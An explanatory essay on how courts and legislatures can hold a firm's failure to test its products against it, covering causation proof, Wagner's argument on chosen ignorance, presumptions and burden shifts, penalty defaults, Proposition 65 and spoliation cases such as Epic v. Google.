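# Adverse inferences and penalty default rules against firms that fail to test their products

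## Why a firm may prefer not to test its product

Adverse inferences and penalty default rules are legal tools for cases where one party has, or could have gathered, information its opponent lacks. A court draws an adverse inference when it concludes something against a party because that party failed to supply evidence. A penalty default rule deliberately disfavours the better-informed party, which can avoid the rule by producing the information. Both matter for product safety because a product's maker can usually find out more cheaply than anyone else whether it is dangerous, but in some kinds of lawsuit the maker is better off not finding out. This incentive comes from the ordinary rules of proof. Much of the writing on the subject concerns chemicals and drugs, and the same problem now arises with AI models.

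### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law lets a person recover money from someone who has wrongfully harmed them. In negligence, the standard claim, the injured person (the claimant, or in American courts the plaintiff) must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken, that the breach caused the injury, and that the claimant suffered actual damage. Many countries add a stricter claim against the makers of defective products, which does not require proof of carelessness but still requires the claimant to connect the product with the injury. Courts decide both kinds of claim on the balance of probabilities, called the preponderance of the evidence in America. The claimant must show that a disputed point is more likely true than not, and loses the point if the evidence is evenly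 balanced.

Causation is often easy to establish. Someone whose power saw throws its blade knows what hurt them and can read the maker's name on the handle. Lin observed in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010) that most injuries from tools and appliances are like this.

Suppose a man cleans engine parts with a solvent for ten years and learns, fifteen years after leaving the job, that he has kidney cancer. Nobody ever tested the solvent for long-term effects. He has to prove general causation, meaning that the solvent can cause kidney cancer at all, and specific causation, meaning that it caused his. According to *The Data Gap* (Cecot, 2020), courts often want proof of general causation from epidemiological studies, which compare illness among people with and without the exposure.

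Specific causation is hard to prove even when such studies exist, because people who were never exposed to a solvent also get kidney cancer. American courts often ask for proof that the exposure doubled the claimant's risk. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 men like him would get the cancer without the solvent, and that 25 in every 100,000 get it after working with the solvent. The solvent then accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, so there is a 60 percent chance that it caused his, and he wins. If only 15 in 100,000 solvent workers get the cancer, the solvent accounts for 5 of the 15 cases and he loses, although it did cause cancer in some of his workmates. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, it explains (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among exposed people, which exceeds one half only when *R* exceeds 2. (This assumes that the solvent adds cases and does not just make inevitable ones occur sooner.)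 Nobody has measured *R* for the untested solvent, and the man's claim fails at an earlier stage because he cannot show that the solvent can cause kidney cancer at all.

### Immunity for ignorance, penalty for knowledge

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the American law professor Wendy Wagner argued that such rules make it rational for a manufacturer to remain ignorant about a product that may cause harm that develops slowly. She called the two halves of her argument "Immunity for Ignorance" and "Penalty for Knowledge".

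Firms that skip their tests can escape liability even though American courts, as Lin sets out, hold manufacturers to a duty to test and treat them as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Nobody can sue over the missing test alone. A claimant must have fallen ill and must prove that the product caused the illness, and every court, on Wagner's account, requires at least some research showing that the product can cause injuries of that kind. If the maker has done none, the job falls to the claimant. In the mid-1990s, testing a single chemical to see whether it caused cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, and the federal testing programme took six to eight years per substance. A sick person has neither the money nor, given the time limits on bringing a claim, the time. An outsider may not even know what to test, because the maker can keep the product's composition a trade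 secret. When the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, surveyed chemical testing for a 1984 study, it had to leave out some products because it could not establish what was in them.

Wagner describes a Michigan case in which parents blamed a mosquito spray used in their city for their child's death from aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. The defence lawyers kept demanding studies that showed an increased risk of the disease in people exposed to that particular spray, but the parents had no realistic way of producing them. The jury found for the defendants.

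If the maker does test and finds a hazard, its study gives the claimant the link that was missing. In some courts, a manufacturer that did "state-of-the-art" research, meaning roughly everything that the knowledge of the day allowed, has a complete defence against hazards that only later science revealed. Wagner thought this defence too unreliable to persuade firms to test. Not every state recognises it, and the claimant usually chooses where to sue. If a judge or jury finds that the testing programme fell slightly short, the firm loses the defence and the claimant can still use the adverse results.

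Incentives outside the courtroom also discourage testing. American statutes typically require firms to report adverse findings to regulators, who may then demand more tests or restrict sales, while a firm with nothing to report has a good chance of escaping notice. A reassuring result is worth little to the firm because no study can show that a risk is zero, customers tend to discount a maker's own safety claims, and rivals selling the same substance share the benefit without paying for it. The managers who would have to fund the tests will probably have moved on by the time anyone falls ill. The economist Steven Shavell, on whose 1992 model Wagner draws, concluded that if courts judge a firm's care by what the firm actually knew, it may choose not to acquire information, however little it costs.

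Wagner looked for evidence of this incentive in data on 43 little-studied chemicals that came under a federal right-to-know law. How often patents mentioned a chemical, a rough measure of commercial interest, had almost no correlation with the number of long-term animal studies on it (0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The number of published court opinions about injuries from a chemical was strongly correlated with the number of epidemiological studies (0.94). This is consistent with research leading to lawsuits, but also with lawsuits leading to research. Joseph Sanders, whose work on the litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin she cites, found that mass filings made the science fashionable and drew in more researchers. Court opinions showed no correlation with long-term animal studies, which Wagner called puzzling. This is awkward for her argument because firms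 can do animal testing before anyone has used the product. She conceded that nobody could yet prove that tort rules cause firms to avoid testing, so her case rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and only loosely on data.

### Which gaps a test would close

Wagner did not hold manufacturers responsible for everything unknown about their products, because some questions can be put to science but not answered by it. The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for such questions in 1972, and toxicology has many of them. Wagner gives an example from the legal scholar Thomas McGarity. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million at the dose people receive, a researcher would have to feed and house six million rodents for eighteen to twenty-four months, half of them exposed to the chemical and half not.

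If a chemical's true cancer risk were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no cancers among *n* animals would be (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent only when *n* reaches about three million. A smaller study could easily find no cancers by luck. The evidence is also limited because researchers cannot ethically feed suspected poisons to people, animals do not always react as humans do, and a study of factory workers may not be able to separate a chemical's effect from that of smoking.

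Wagner calls the remaining uncertainty "preventable uncertainty" because affordable testing would have resolved it. The National Research Council had listed 33 laboratory tests that together give a general picture of whether a chemical can cause cancer, birth defects, or damage to the nerves or the reproductive system. For a chemical that few people encounter, 11 of them might be enough, and one or two would be enough for a first screening. The results are rough, often accurate only to within several orders of magnitude, but they help distinguish chemicals that are probably harmless from those that may be seriously harmful.

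Wagner argues that the causation rule is wrong to make the claimant bear both the uncertainty that science cannot resolve and the uncertainty that the defendant could have resolved but chose not to. There are arguments for leaving the loss with the claimant in the first case, but they are much weaker in the second. Her example is toxic shock syndrome, a severe illness that spread among women using tampons around 1980. One manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, had received 150 complaints of the more serious kind over the preceding five years but had not studied whether tampons contributed to vaginal infections. The federal disease-control agency asked manufacturers for safety research and got almost nothing. It then ran its own second study and within three to four weeks traced the illness to a bacterium that thrived when women used tampons.

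Finding out whether a product is harmful can cost far more than a screening test. In 2001, a group of West Virginia residents sued the chemical company DuPont over C-8, a substance it had used to make Teflon since the 1950s, which they said had contaminated their water. They blamed C-8 for more than thirty diseases but had no epidemiological study linking it to any of them. Cecot writes that most courts would have dismissed the case, but this one allowed the residents to sue as a class. DuPont then agreed to pay for a $20 million study, which linked C-8 to six of the diseases. DuPont could have prevented the uncertainty, but not for the price of a screening test. A defendant might also note that the study did not confirm most of the links the residents had alleged.

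In the 1990s, Wagner put the share of chemicals in commerce with no toxicity research at over 80 percent. That figure rests on a 1984 National Research Council study, which estimated that about 80 percent of 48,523 unregulated chemicals had no toxicity information, compared with 25 percent of drugs and their ingredients. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined the roughly 3,000 chemicals that American firms made or imported in the largest volumes. Lin reports that it found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for 7 percent. EPA's *Now Available* (2025) puts the number of chemicals in active American use at 42,578, and according to *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* most chemicals in commerce still lack the data needed to assess their hazards. This share can't be compared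 directly with Wagner's, because a chemical can have some toxicity research and still lack the data needed to assess its hazards.

Some of the missing research may exist in company files. Wagner thought widespread secret testing was unlikely, given how courts had treated firms whose own files showed they knew of a hazard. She added that, for a plaintiff, a hidden study is much the same as no study.

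### Where the incentive weakens

The argument concerns slow harm that nobody can trace to a source. If a product injures people at once, they can prove causation without the maker's tests, and a firm that did not test has only lost its chance to prevent the injury. The same is true of a signature disease, one so rare without a particular exposure that the diagnosis points to its cause. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, is the usual example. Even with an ordinary disease, Lin notes, a user of the product may be able to sue over the lack of a warning that it *might* be dangerous, without first proving that it is. Juries also occasionally find for claimants on thin evidence of causation. Wagner read those verdicts as punishment for firms that had never done basic tests. If she was right, not testing is riskier for firms than the formal rule suggests.

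Firms have reasons to test besides tort law. Makers of drugs and pesticides must submit safety data before they can sell, which is why Wagner's article deals mainly with industrial chemicals rather than medicines. Reputation and customers' questions also give firms reason to test, though George Eads and Peter Reuter, who studied how companies design for safety, thought that reputation loses much of its force when decades separate the sale from the illness. Wagner discussed one apparent exception, Monsanto, whose chief executive said in 1981 that the company led the way in testing whatever regulators required. Wagner was not convinced, because Monsanto later objected to an EPA rule requiring two screening tests on several of its chemicals, at an estimated $200,000 to $328,000 per chemical.

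The man suing over the solvent falls outside those limits. Laboratory tests might have gone a long way towards showing whether it can cause kidney cancer before it was sold, and the firm he is suing was the only party with the means and opportunity to run them. Under the ordinary rules he loses, and the firm is better off than a competitor that tested, found a hazard and recorded it. Wagner proposed changing the causation rule, and other lawyers and legislators have tried other remedies. All of these remedies have to settle what a court should do when a fact is unknown because the defendant did not test for it.

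## Inference, presumption, burden shift and penalty default

If nobody knows whether the solvent can cause kidney cancer, the rules on the burden of proof decide the man's case. That burden consists of two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence on a point for a court to decide it. If a claimant offers too little, an American judge ends the case without asking the jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince whoever decides the facts, and a tie goes against the party that carries it. On causation, the man carries both. A court or legislature that wants to help him can leave both burdens with him but let the jury draw a conclusion from the missing test. It can instead move the burden of production to the firm, move both burdens, or treat causation as proven whatever the evidence.

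### Four rules, from weakest to strongest

An inference is a step in someone's reasoning. Jurors who learn that a firm never tested its solvent might infer that it feared the result. If the inference is permissive, the judge tells jurors that they may draw it. If it is mandatory, they must draw it, but it may be narrow. Even if jurors must assume that a cancer test of the solvent would have had an unfavorable result, a plaintiff with cancer still has to persuade them that the solvent caused it.

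A rebuttable presumption does more, because it changes what the opponent has to do. For example, proof that someone posted a letter raises a presumption that it arrived, and the court treats the arrival as a fact unless the other side answers. In federal courts, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2011), gives the opponent the burden of producing evidence to rebut the presumption but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party that already had it. According to *Federal Rule 301*, a textbook section on the rule, the opponent meets this burden by offering evidence from which a reasonable jury could find the presumed fact untrue. On the usual reading, the presumption then drops out of the case. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory and trace it to the nineteenth-century evidence scholar James Bradley Thayer.

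A later scholar, Edmund Morgan, favoured a stronger rule, under which a presumption also moves the burden of persuasion, so the opponent has to convince the jury that the presumed fact is untrue. The Supreme Court's draft of Rule 301 adopted Morgan's rule, but Congress changed the draft before enactment. Congress can still attach the stronger kind of presumption to a particular statute. Lawyers often reserve the phrase "burden shift" for this kind.

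State law matters more than Rule 301 to someone suing over a solvent, because most American product claims arise under state law. Rule 302, which OpenJurist reproduces in *Presumptions in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, leaves the effect of a presumption in such cases to state law, even in federal court. The states differ. Under the 1977 committee comment to Minnesota's Rule 301, *Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. Rule 301 of the Indiana Rules of Evidence (2014) also leaves the burden of persuasion where it was, but it gives the presumption "continuing effect" after contrary evidence comes in. Under California's Evidence Code, some presumptions shift only the burden of production, while others require the opponent to prove that the presumed fact is untrue.

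The strongest rule fixes the outcome. Suppose a statute provided that a firm which sells a solvent without testing it for cancer counts as the cause of any kidney cancer among the people who work with it. The firm would lose on causation whatever evidence it brought to court. Lawyers call this a conclusive presumption, but the textbook section *Key Points* classes such presumptions as substantive rules of law. That seems right, because the claimant would have to prove exposure, illness and a missing test instead of causation.

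### The solvent claim under each rule

Neither Rule 301 nor its state versions would help the man by themselves, because they govern the effect of presumptions that come from somewhere else. So suppose that a court or legislature has attached each of the four rules to the same trigger. The man has to show that he worked with the solvent, that he has kidney cancer and that the maker never tested for long-term effects. Suppose also that each rule covers both general and specific causation. (A rule that covered only general causation would not get him far, since he would still need a figure for the risk to show that the solvent caused his own cancer.)

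In one version of his case there are no studies. In the other, by the time of the trial, university researchers have studied solvent workers and found about 14.3 cases of the cancer per 100,000, against 10 per 100,000 among similar men who never used the solvent. The solvent accounts for 4.3 of the 14.3 cases, so there is a 30 percent chance that it caused his cancer.

| Rule | No studies | Evidence puts causation at 30 percent |
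|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burdens | He loses before reaching a jury | He loses |
| Permissive inference | He may win, if the court accepts the inference in place of other evidence | He loses unless the inference lifts the jury's estimate above 50 percent |
| Presumption that moves production | He wins if the firm offers no rebuttal evidence, and probably loses if it does | He loses |
| Presumption that moves both burdens | He wins unless the firm can persuade the jury | He loses |
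| Rule that fixes the outcome | He wins | He wins |

When there are no studies, the two presumptions differ in how much evidence the firm needs to overcome them. The firm might call an expert to say that most people with kidney cancer never touched the solvent and that nobody has found a way in which it could cause tumours. If a reasonable jury could believe the expert and find for the firm, a presumption under Rule 301 disappears, and the claimant still has the burden of persuasion and no evidence. If the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, the firm must persuade the jury that its solvent probably did not cause the cancer, and an expert with no study of the solvent may not manage that. But a jury could find for the firm simply because most chemicals do not cause kidney cancer, so the claimant's advantage depends on courts refusing to treat such generalities as proof.

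Shifting the burden of persuasion to the firm does not help the claimant if the study puts the probability that the solvent caused his cancer at 30 percent. The firm then has to show that the solvent probably did not cause the cancer, and the study implies a 70 percent chance that it did not. A claimant who carries the burden wins if the probability of causation is above one half. If the firm carries the burden, the claimant also wins at exactly one half, and that is the only case in which the two rules give different results. In practice, a burden shift matters most when there is no evidence to weigh, which is the situation a firm creates by not testing.

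If the probability of causation starts at 30 percent, an adverse inference can change the outcome only if it is strong. The starting odds are 3 to 7, so to bring them above even, jurors would have to think the firm's failure to test more than 2.3 times as likely if the solvent caused the cancer as if it did not. They might reasonably think so of a firm that saw worrying signs and cancelled a planned study. A firm that never tests anything would have skipped this test either way, so its failure to test is no evidence about whether the solvent caused the cancer.

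The man wins in both versions only under the rule that fixes the outcome, because that rule makes the firm pay for background cases, the cancers that would have happened without the solvent. Among 100,000 workers, the firm would pay for 14.3 cases on average when its solvent caused 4.3 of them. Because the firm would pay for more than three times as many cases as it caused, the rule needs a justification other than accuracy.

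### Penalty defaults in contract law

One such justification comes from contract law. When a contract leaves something out, courts fill the gap with a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Most defaults imitate what the parties would probably have chosen. If a contract for the sale of goods in America doesn't specify a price, for example, the buyer owes a reasonable price at the time of delivery. In their 1989 article *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts sometimes do better to choose a term that the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default. A party that dislikes the term will bargain for a different one, and in doing so will reveal information it would otherwise have withheld.

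Their main example was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A miller sent away a broken crankshaft, the carrier delivered it late, and the miller sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. The court held that he could not recover them unless the carrier had known of the special circumstances that made delay so expensive. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, explains that a miller would prefer a rule that let him recover everything, but he could then stay silent about his unusually large potential loss and pass the risk to a carrier who didn't know about it. Under the *Hadley* rule, he has to tell the carrier about the potential loss if he wants to be able to recover it.

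The information has value because the carrier can act on it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of delay, which would cost an ordinary customer £5 and the miller £100, and special handling for £8 would prevent it. Special handling is a waste for the ordinary customer, whose expected loss is 50p, but worth buying for the miller, whose expected loss is £10. The carrier cannot tell them apart unless the miller discloses the larger loss.

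A customer may still prefer to keep quiet under a penalty default. Barry Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, pointed out that the standard analysis treats the loss from a breach as certain when it is a matter of chance. When the loss is uncertain, a customer who asks for special terms also reveals that he is expensive to serve, so he may do better by paying the ordinary price and accepting the penalty. Adler still thought penalty defaults could be efficient, but in fewer circumstances than people had assumed.

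The law professor Eric Posner raised a more basic objection, that such rules do not exist. Some twenty articles had made penalty defaults their central subject by the time of Posner (2006), *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, quotes his verdict that the penalty default is "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". *Hadley* shows how such a disagreement can arise. If most customers face small losses and would rather have cheap carriage than full cover, the rule gives most people what they want and penalises only the unusual miller. The outcome is the same whether a court adopted the rule to suit the majority or to make the miller disclose his risk, so one cannot identify a penalty default just from who loses.

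Ayres (2006) replied in the same symposium with *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. The "should" was a response to the economist Eric Maskin, who had asked whether penalty defaults have any theoretical rationale. Ayres's abstract, printed in the Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3*, describes Posner as attacking the claim that these rules exist and Maskin as seeming to deny that they are efficient.

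Boardman later agreed with Ayres that penalty defaults exist but was much less enthusiastic about their results. Her example is *contra proferentem*, the doctrine that courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. Contrary to Posner, she thinks it is a penalty default, at least in insurance, where many courts apply it to punish insurers for vague clauses and to make them write clearer ones. But she thinks it works badly, because policyholders are hard to inform and an insurer can be indifferent to a penalty that falls equally on its competitors and that its customers end up paying for.

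Posner's denial that contract law contains penalty defaults matters less outside that field, because a legislature could write one for untested solvents whether or not *Hadley* is one. Boardman's doubts carry over more easily. If every maker of a solvent leaves it untested and faces the same liability, they can all raise their prices and still not test. A maker that tested could escape the liability and undercut the others, unless those rivals sold the same chemical and could rely on its test results.

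### Testing in place of bargaining

The man who cleaned engine parts probably never dealt with the solvent's maker, and people harmed by a factory's emissions do not buy the product. They have no contract with the firm to rewrite, so in tort the firm has to escape the penalty by testing, and the rule works differently than it does in contract.

A party to a contract can refuse a new term, so the carrier can demand as much detail as it likes before agreeing to cover the miller's profits. Future cancer patients cannot do this when a firm decides what to test, so the law has to specify in advance what counts as enough. Ayres raised a similar problem for contracts in a later article, *Regulating Opt-Out*, where he complained that scholars had spent two decades on which default to choose and had neglected how parties should be able to opt out of it.

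The miller also had information about his own business to reveal, but the solvent's maker may have none. Karkkainen extends the idea of penalty defaults to this case, arguing that a harsh default can lead a firm to produce new information as well as disclose what it has. He thinks this is especially useful when the firm lacks the information but is the party best placed to get it. That situation closely matches Wagner's preventable uncertainty.

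Under the strongest rule, a firm that did not test before selling pays for every case, so testing reduces its liability only if the risk turns out to be small. Suppose again that 10 of 100,000 workers would get kidney cancer anyway. If the true figure is 14.3 cases, the untested firm pays for all of them and a firm that tested pays for none, because no worker can show more than a 30 percent chance that the solvent was responsible. If the true figure is 25 cases, the untested firm pays for all 25, and so does the firm that tested, because each worker can now show a 60 percent chance. A firm that already suspects a risk this large gains nothing in court by confirming it and, like Adler's silent customer, may prefer to stay among the untested. Testing would still let it reformulate or withdraw the product before anyone fell ill. Staying ignorant also no longer saves it money, as it does under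 the ordinary rules, where it pays for no cases if nobody tests and for 25 if somebody does.

A burden shift is weaker here because the firm can wait. It can sell the solvent untested and commission a study only if somebody sues, and if the study puts the chance of causation at 30 percent, the firm wins. By then the workers have been exposed for ten years. A penalty that the firm can avoid only by testing before sale prevents this, but it also ignores good evidence that arrives later.

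Delay weakens all of these rules. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a $10 million award twenty years from now costs a firm about $2.6 million today. By Wagner's figures, a single cancer test could cost more than that, so testing might not save the firm money even if the award were certain. The chance that no one will sue reduces the expected cost of the award further.

### Karkkainen's regulatory version

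Karkkainen, a law professor, collected examples of "regulatory penalty defaults" in environmental regulation. He uses the phrase for harsh requirements that a firm or agency can avoid by offering an acceptable alternative. For instance, American law forbids harm to the habitat of endangered species whatever the cost, but landowners can escape the prohibition with a conservation plan that satisfies the Fish and Wildlife Service. Karkkainen's main example is Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986.

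Under Proposition 65, a business must give a "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone it exposes to a chemical on the state's list of known causes of cancer or reproductive harm. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce them. No warning is required if the exposure poses no significant risk, which for cancer means no more than one extra case per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The business must prove this with evidence comparable in scientific quality to the evidence used to list the chemical.

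Karkkainen attributes much of the law's effect to its vagueness about warnings. A factory manager may not know who breathes the plant's emissions, and polluters that relied on newspaper notices have been sued on the ground that the notices reached the wrong people. A state agency can remove the uncertainty by setting a numerical exposure limit, and a firm that stays below it does not have to warn anyone. So firms have a reason to give regulators the toxicity and exposure data needed to set limits. California had set nearly three hundred limits by the time Karkkainen wrote.

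The evidence on pollution itself is less clear. David Roe, who co-wrote Proposition 65, credited it with an 85 percent fall in airborne emissions of carcinogens in California between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 percent nationally. Roe was not a neutral judge, and conventional regulation and a federal programme that made firms publish their emissions also contributed, among other causes.

A bigger problem for the untested solvent is that Proposition 65 applies only to chemicals already "known to the state" to be harmful. It gives firms a reason to find out how much of a listed chemical people absorb and how dangerous that dose is, but a chemical that nobody has studied does not get onto the list. The law therefore leaves a firm that never runs the first test no worse off. To encourage testing, a penalty default would have to apply when a firm has not tested.

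### Finding the truth, punishing, and forcing information out

A court that holds a missing test against a firm may be trying to decide the case correctly, to punish the firm, or to make other firms test. These aims lead to different rules, but courts and scholars often fail to separate them. The judges in Boardman's insurance cases want both to punish vague drafting and to get clearer contracts. Courts have the same mix of motives when they sanction spoliation, the destruction of evidence that a party should have kept.

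If the aim is truth, the missing test should count exactly as much as it helps show whether the solvent is dangerous. Sometimes it helps a good deal and sometimes not at all, depending partly on what other firms do. Once the makers of safe solvents routinely test them to avoid a penalty, the untested solvents will on average be more dangerous, so a failure to test will be stronger evidence of danger than it was before the penalty.

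Punishment depends on blame, so a firm that cancelled a study because it feared the result deserves a harsher punishment than one that never thought of running a study, even if both firms' solvents turn out to be harmless. Punishment does not require the money to go to this particular man, whose cancer may have nothing to do with the solvent. A fine would punish the firm just as well.

A rule meant to make firms produce information can work even if it gives the wrong result in some cases. If the solvent caused 30 percent of the workers' cancers, the rule compensates seven workers whose cancers had other causes for every three whose cancers came from the solvent, and its defenders have to argue that the tests it prompts justify those extra payments. The rule can apply to firms that failed to test through carelessness as well as those that avoided testing deliberately, since both could have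 run the test. But it only makes sense when the firm could have prevented the uncertainty, since otherwise the firm cannot avoid the penalty. Firms also have to know about the rule when they decide whether to test. A judge who invents the penalty at trial, decades after the sale, cannot make that defendant test in time to help the people it exposed, and influences other firms only if they expect later judges to do the same.

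## Evidence that was destroyed and evidence that never existed

Judges were holding missing evidence against the party responsible for it by 1722, when the Court of King's Bench in London decided *Armory v Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was worth. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and removed the stones. The master offered the boy three halfpence, and when the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, he got only the empty socket. At the trial, jewellers told the jury the value of the best stone that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice directed the jury to award that sum unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not "of the finest water" (the greatest clarity).

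The goldsmith could escape the presumption by handing over the jewel. If it had been a poor one, producing it would have saved him money, so his failure to do so was good evidence that it was valuable. The socket also helped, because it proved that a jewel had existed and limited its size. The man who cleaned engine parts with the untested solvent has nothing like the socket. Because there is no test result for the maker to hide, he has to argue that the maker should have tested the solvent.

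### What a court needs before it punishes a loss

Suppose instead that the solvent's maker had fed the solvent to rats, seen tumours and thrown the results away. American courts would treat this as a question of spoliation. To get an adverse inference, the man would have to show that the firm had a duty to keep the study when it threw it out. That duty usually begins when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit to which the evidence would be relevant. If the firm cleared out its old files in 1995 and the first worker fell ill in 2010, the man might be unable to show that the duty had begun. In the official note in EDRM's *Rule 37*, the committee that drafted the federal rule on lost electronic data cautioned judges against hindsight, because the events that alert a firm to a possible lawsuit often give it little idea of what the case will be about.

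He would also have to show that the study is gone, that the firm lost it with a "culpable state of mind", and that it was relevant to his claim. The study is relevant if a reasonable jury could think it would have helped him, perhaps because a technician remembers the tumours. Courts try not to demand too much proof of relevance, because that would reward firms for destroying evidence thoroughly.

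A judge who is satisfied on all of this can sanction the firm by making it pay the other side's legal costs, letting the jury hear about the loss, or telling jurors that they may or must presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the firm. In the worst cases the judge can enter judgment against the firm. Adverse inferences are rare. In *Sekisui American Corp. v. Hart* (2013), a federal judge in New York remarked that she was giving her third adverse inference instruction over lost electronic data in about 4,000 civil cases. Her count doesn't measure how often people destroy evidence, because judges don't learn of destruction that is well hidden.

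Jurors may draw a similar inference even when nothing has been destroyed. If only one side could realistically call a witness who knows what happened, and it does not, they may conclude that the testimony would have hurt that side. The US Supreme Court stated this missing-witness rule in *Graves v. United States* (1893), but held that the prosecutor should not have commented on the absence of Graves's wife, because the law at the time did not allow her to testify. Judges can give a similar instruction about documents that a party has and does not present. A solvent maker that withholds a rat study risks that instruction, but a maker that never did the study has nothing to present. Its position resembles that of Graves, except that it chose not to do the study, while Graves had no control over the rule that barred his wife's testimony.

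### Whether carelessness is enough

Courts have disagreed most about the state of mind required for an adverse inference. In 2001 Residential Funding Corporation and DeGeorge were suing each other for breach of contract. DeGeorge had asked for emails, but Residential Funding produced none from October to December 1998, the most important period, saying it could not retrieve them from its back-up tapes. It handed over the tapes three days before the trial was due to start. Within four days of getting them, DeGeorge's contractor had found 950,000 emails on the November and December tapes. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury to presume that the missing emails were unfavourable, because she thought Residential Funding had shown neither bad faith nor gross negligence. The jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million.

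In *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp*, Cabranes (2002) wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, that ordinary negligence could be enough fault to support an adverse inference. He adopted an earlier judge's argument that losing evidence through carelessness harms the other side as much as destroying it deliberately, and that whoever was responsible for the loss should bear the risk that the evidence was damaging. On this view the inference is meant to restore the balance between the parties and does not depend on assuming bad faith.

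As far as anyone could tell, the inference would have been misleading in that case. Residential Funding turned over the 4,000 emails that DeGeorge's contractor had managed to print. Thirty were relevant to DeGeorge's request, and none seemed to damage Residential Funding. Because the emails had arrived late but still existed, the appeals court sent the case back so that DeGeorge could look for any that might have changed the verdict.

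Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in December 2015, rejects Cabranes's approach for electronic data. It applies when a party should have kept data for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do no more than is necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of the data's use in the lawsuit before presuming that the data was unfavourable, telling a jury to presume so, or ending the case.

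The drafters reasoned that carelessness is no evidence of what lost records contained, because careless people lose helpful and harmful records alike. They thought an inference might tip the trial in a way the records would not have. They also worried that companies were spending too much on storage for fear of severe sanctions. The Second Circuit accepted the change in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), where a man whom police had tased sought an adverse inference from a missing video. The court held that a judge or jury must find the intent more likely than not, and that its own negligence standard no longer applies to electronic data.

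Elsewhere, negligence can still be enough for an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, lists five federal appeals courts that had accepted negligence in at least some circumstances, and notes that the amendment does not change the law on physical evidence. Commercial Division Blog's *Adverse Inference Charge Appropriate Even Where Evidence Negligently Destroyed* (2015) reports that New York's highest court also allows the inference for negligent destruction. A firm that carelessly loses a paper notebook of test results may therefore face an inference that it would avoid in federal court if the results had been on a server.

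### Why California refused a separate claim

An adverse inference helps only in the lawsuit that the lost evidence concerned. Some lower courts in California had gone further and let people sue over the destruction itself. The state's Supreme Court ended most such suits between the original parties in a case brought for Kristopher Bowyer, a child who allegedly was deprived of oxygen by a hospital during his birth. The hospital could not find the strips that recorded his heartbeat during labour, and his lawyer added a claim that it had destroyed them on purpose.

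Kennard (1998), in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court*, called such destruction a grave wrong but refused to allow the claim, partly because California already had other remedies: the adverse inference, sanctions during the lawsuit, professional discipline for lawyers and a criminal penalty. She thought these worked because reported cases of deliberate destruction were uncommon, but that is weak evidence, since destruction can go unnoticed. She also wanted lawsuits to end. California does not let a losing party sue a witness for perjury, because every disappointed litigant could then start again, and she saw no reason to treat destroyed evidence differently.

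She also reasoned that even if jurors accepted that the heartbeat strips were unfavourable to the hospital, they could only guess how unfavourable, and so whether the boy would have won with them. They would have to retry the original case without seeing the strips. She added that if companies faced damages for anything they had thrown away, they might keep worthless papers for ever. The ruling covers cases where the victim knew or should have known of the destruction before the original case was decided. In *Coprich v. Superior Court* (2000), a case about a car from a fatal accident, the California Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to negligent destruction.

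A claim for damages over a missing safety test would face the same problem in a worse form. The heartbeat strips once contained data, but nobody can say what a study of the solvent would have found, or even which animals and doses it would have used.

### Deleted chats and messages nobody wrote

Some firms neither destroy records nor avoid making them, but arrange their business so that few survive. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them. In 2020 the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, and state governments brought similar cases. Google told staff involved in the cases to keep relevant material, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Violated Order to Save Evidence, Antitrust Judge Says* (2023), it let almost 360 of them decide which chats to keep.

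Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps and that its huge production of emails and contracts already covered anything the plaintiffs had lost. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes both arguments. Judge James Donato rejected them in March 2023. He found that Google had not checked whether anyone was saving chats, and that it had meant to keep them out of the litigation, which is the finding that Rule 37(e) requires. He also found, as Legal Dive reported, that Google had wrongly told the court it could not change the chat settings for individual employees. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue and put off any further sanction until he could see how much the loss mattered. At the trial in December 2023, he told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. They found for Epic, though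 no one can say how much the instruction contributed.

Donato punished Google for its conduct after the lawsuits began. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that the "overall propriety of Chat is not in issue." So a company may run a system that deletes its messages daily, as long as it stops the deletion once it has a duty to preserve them.

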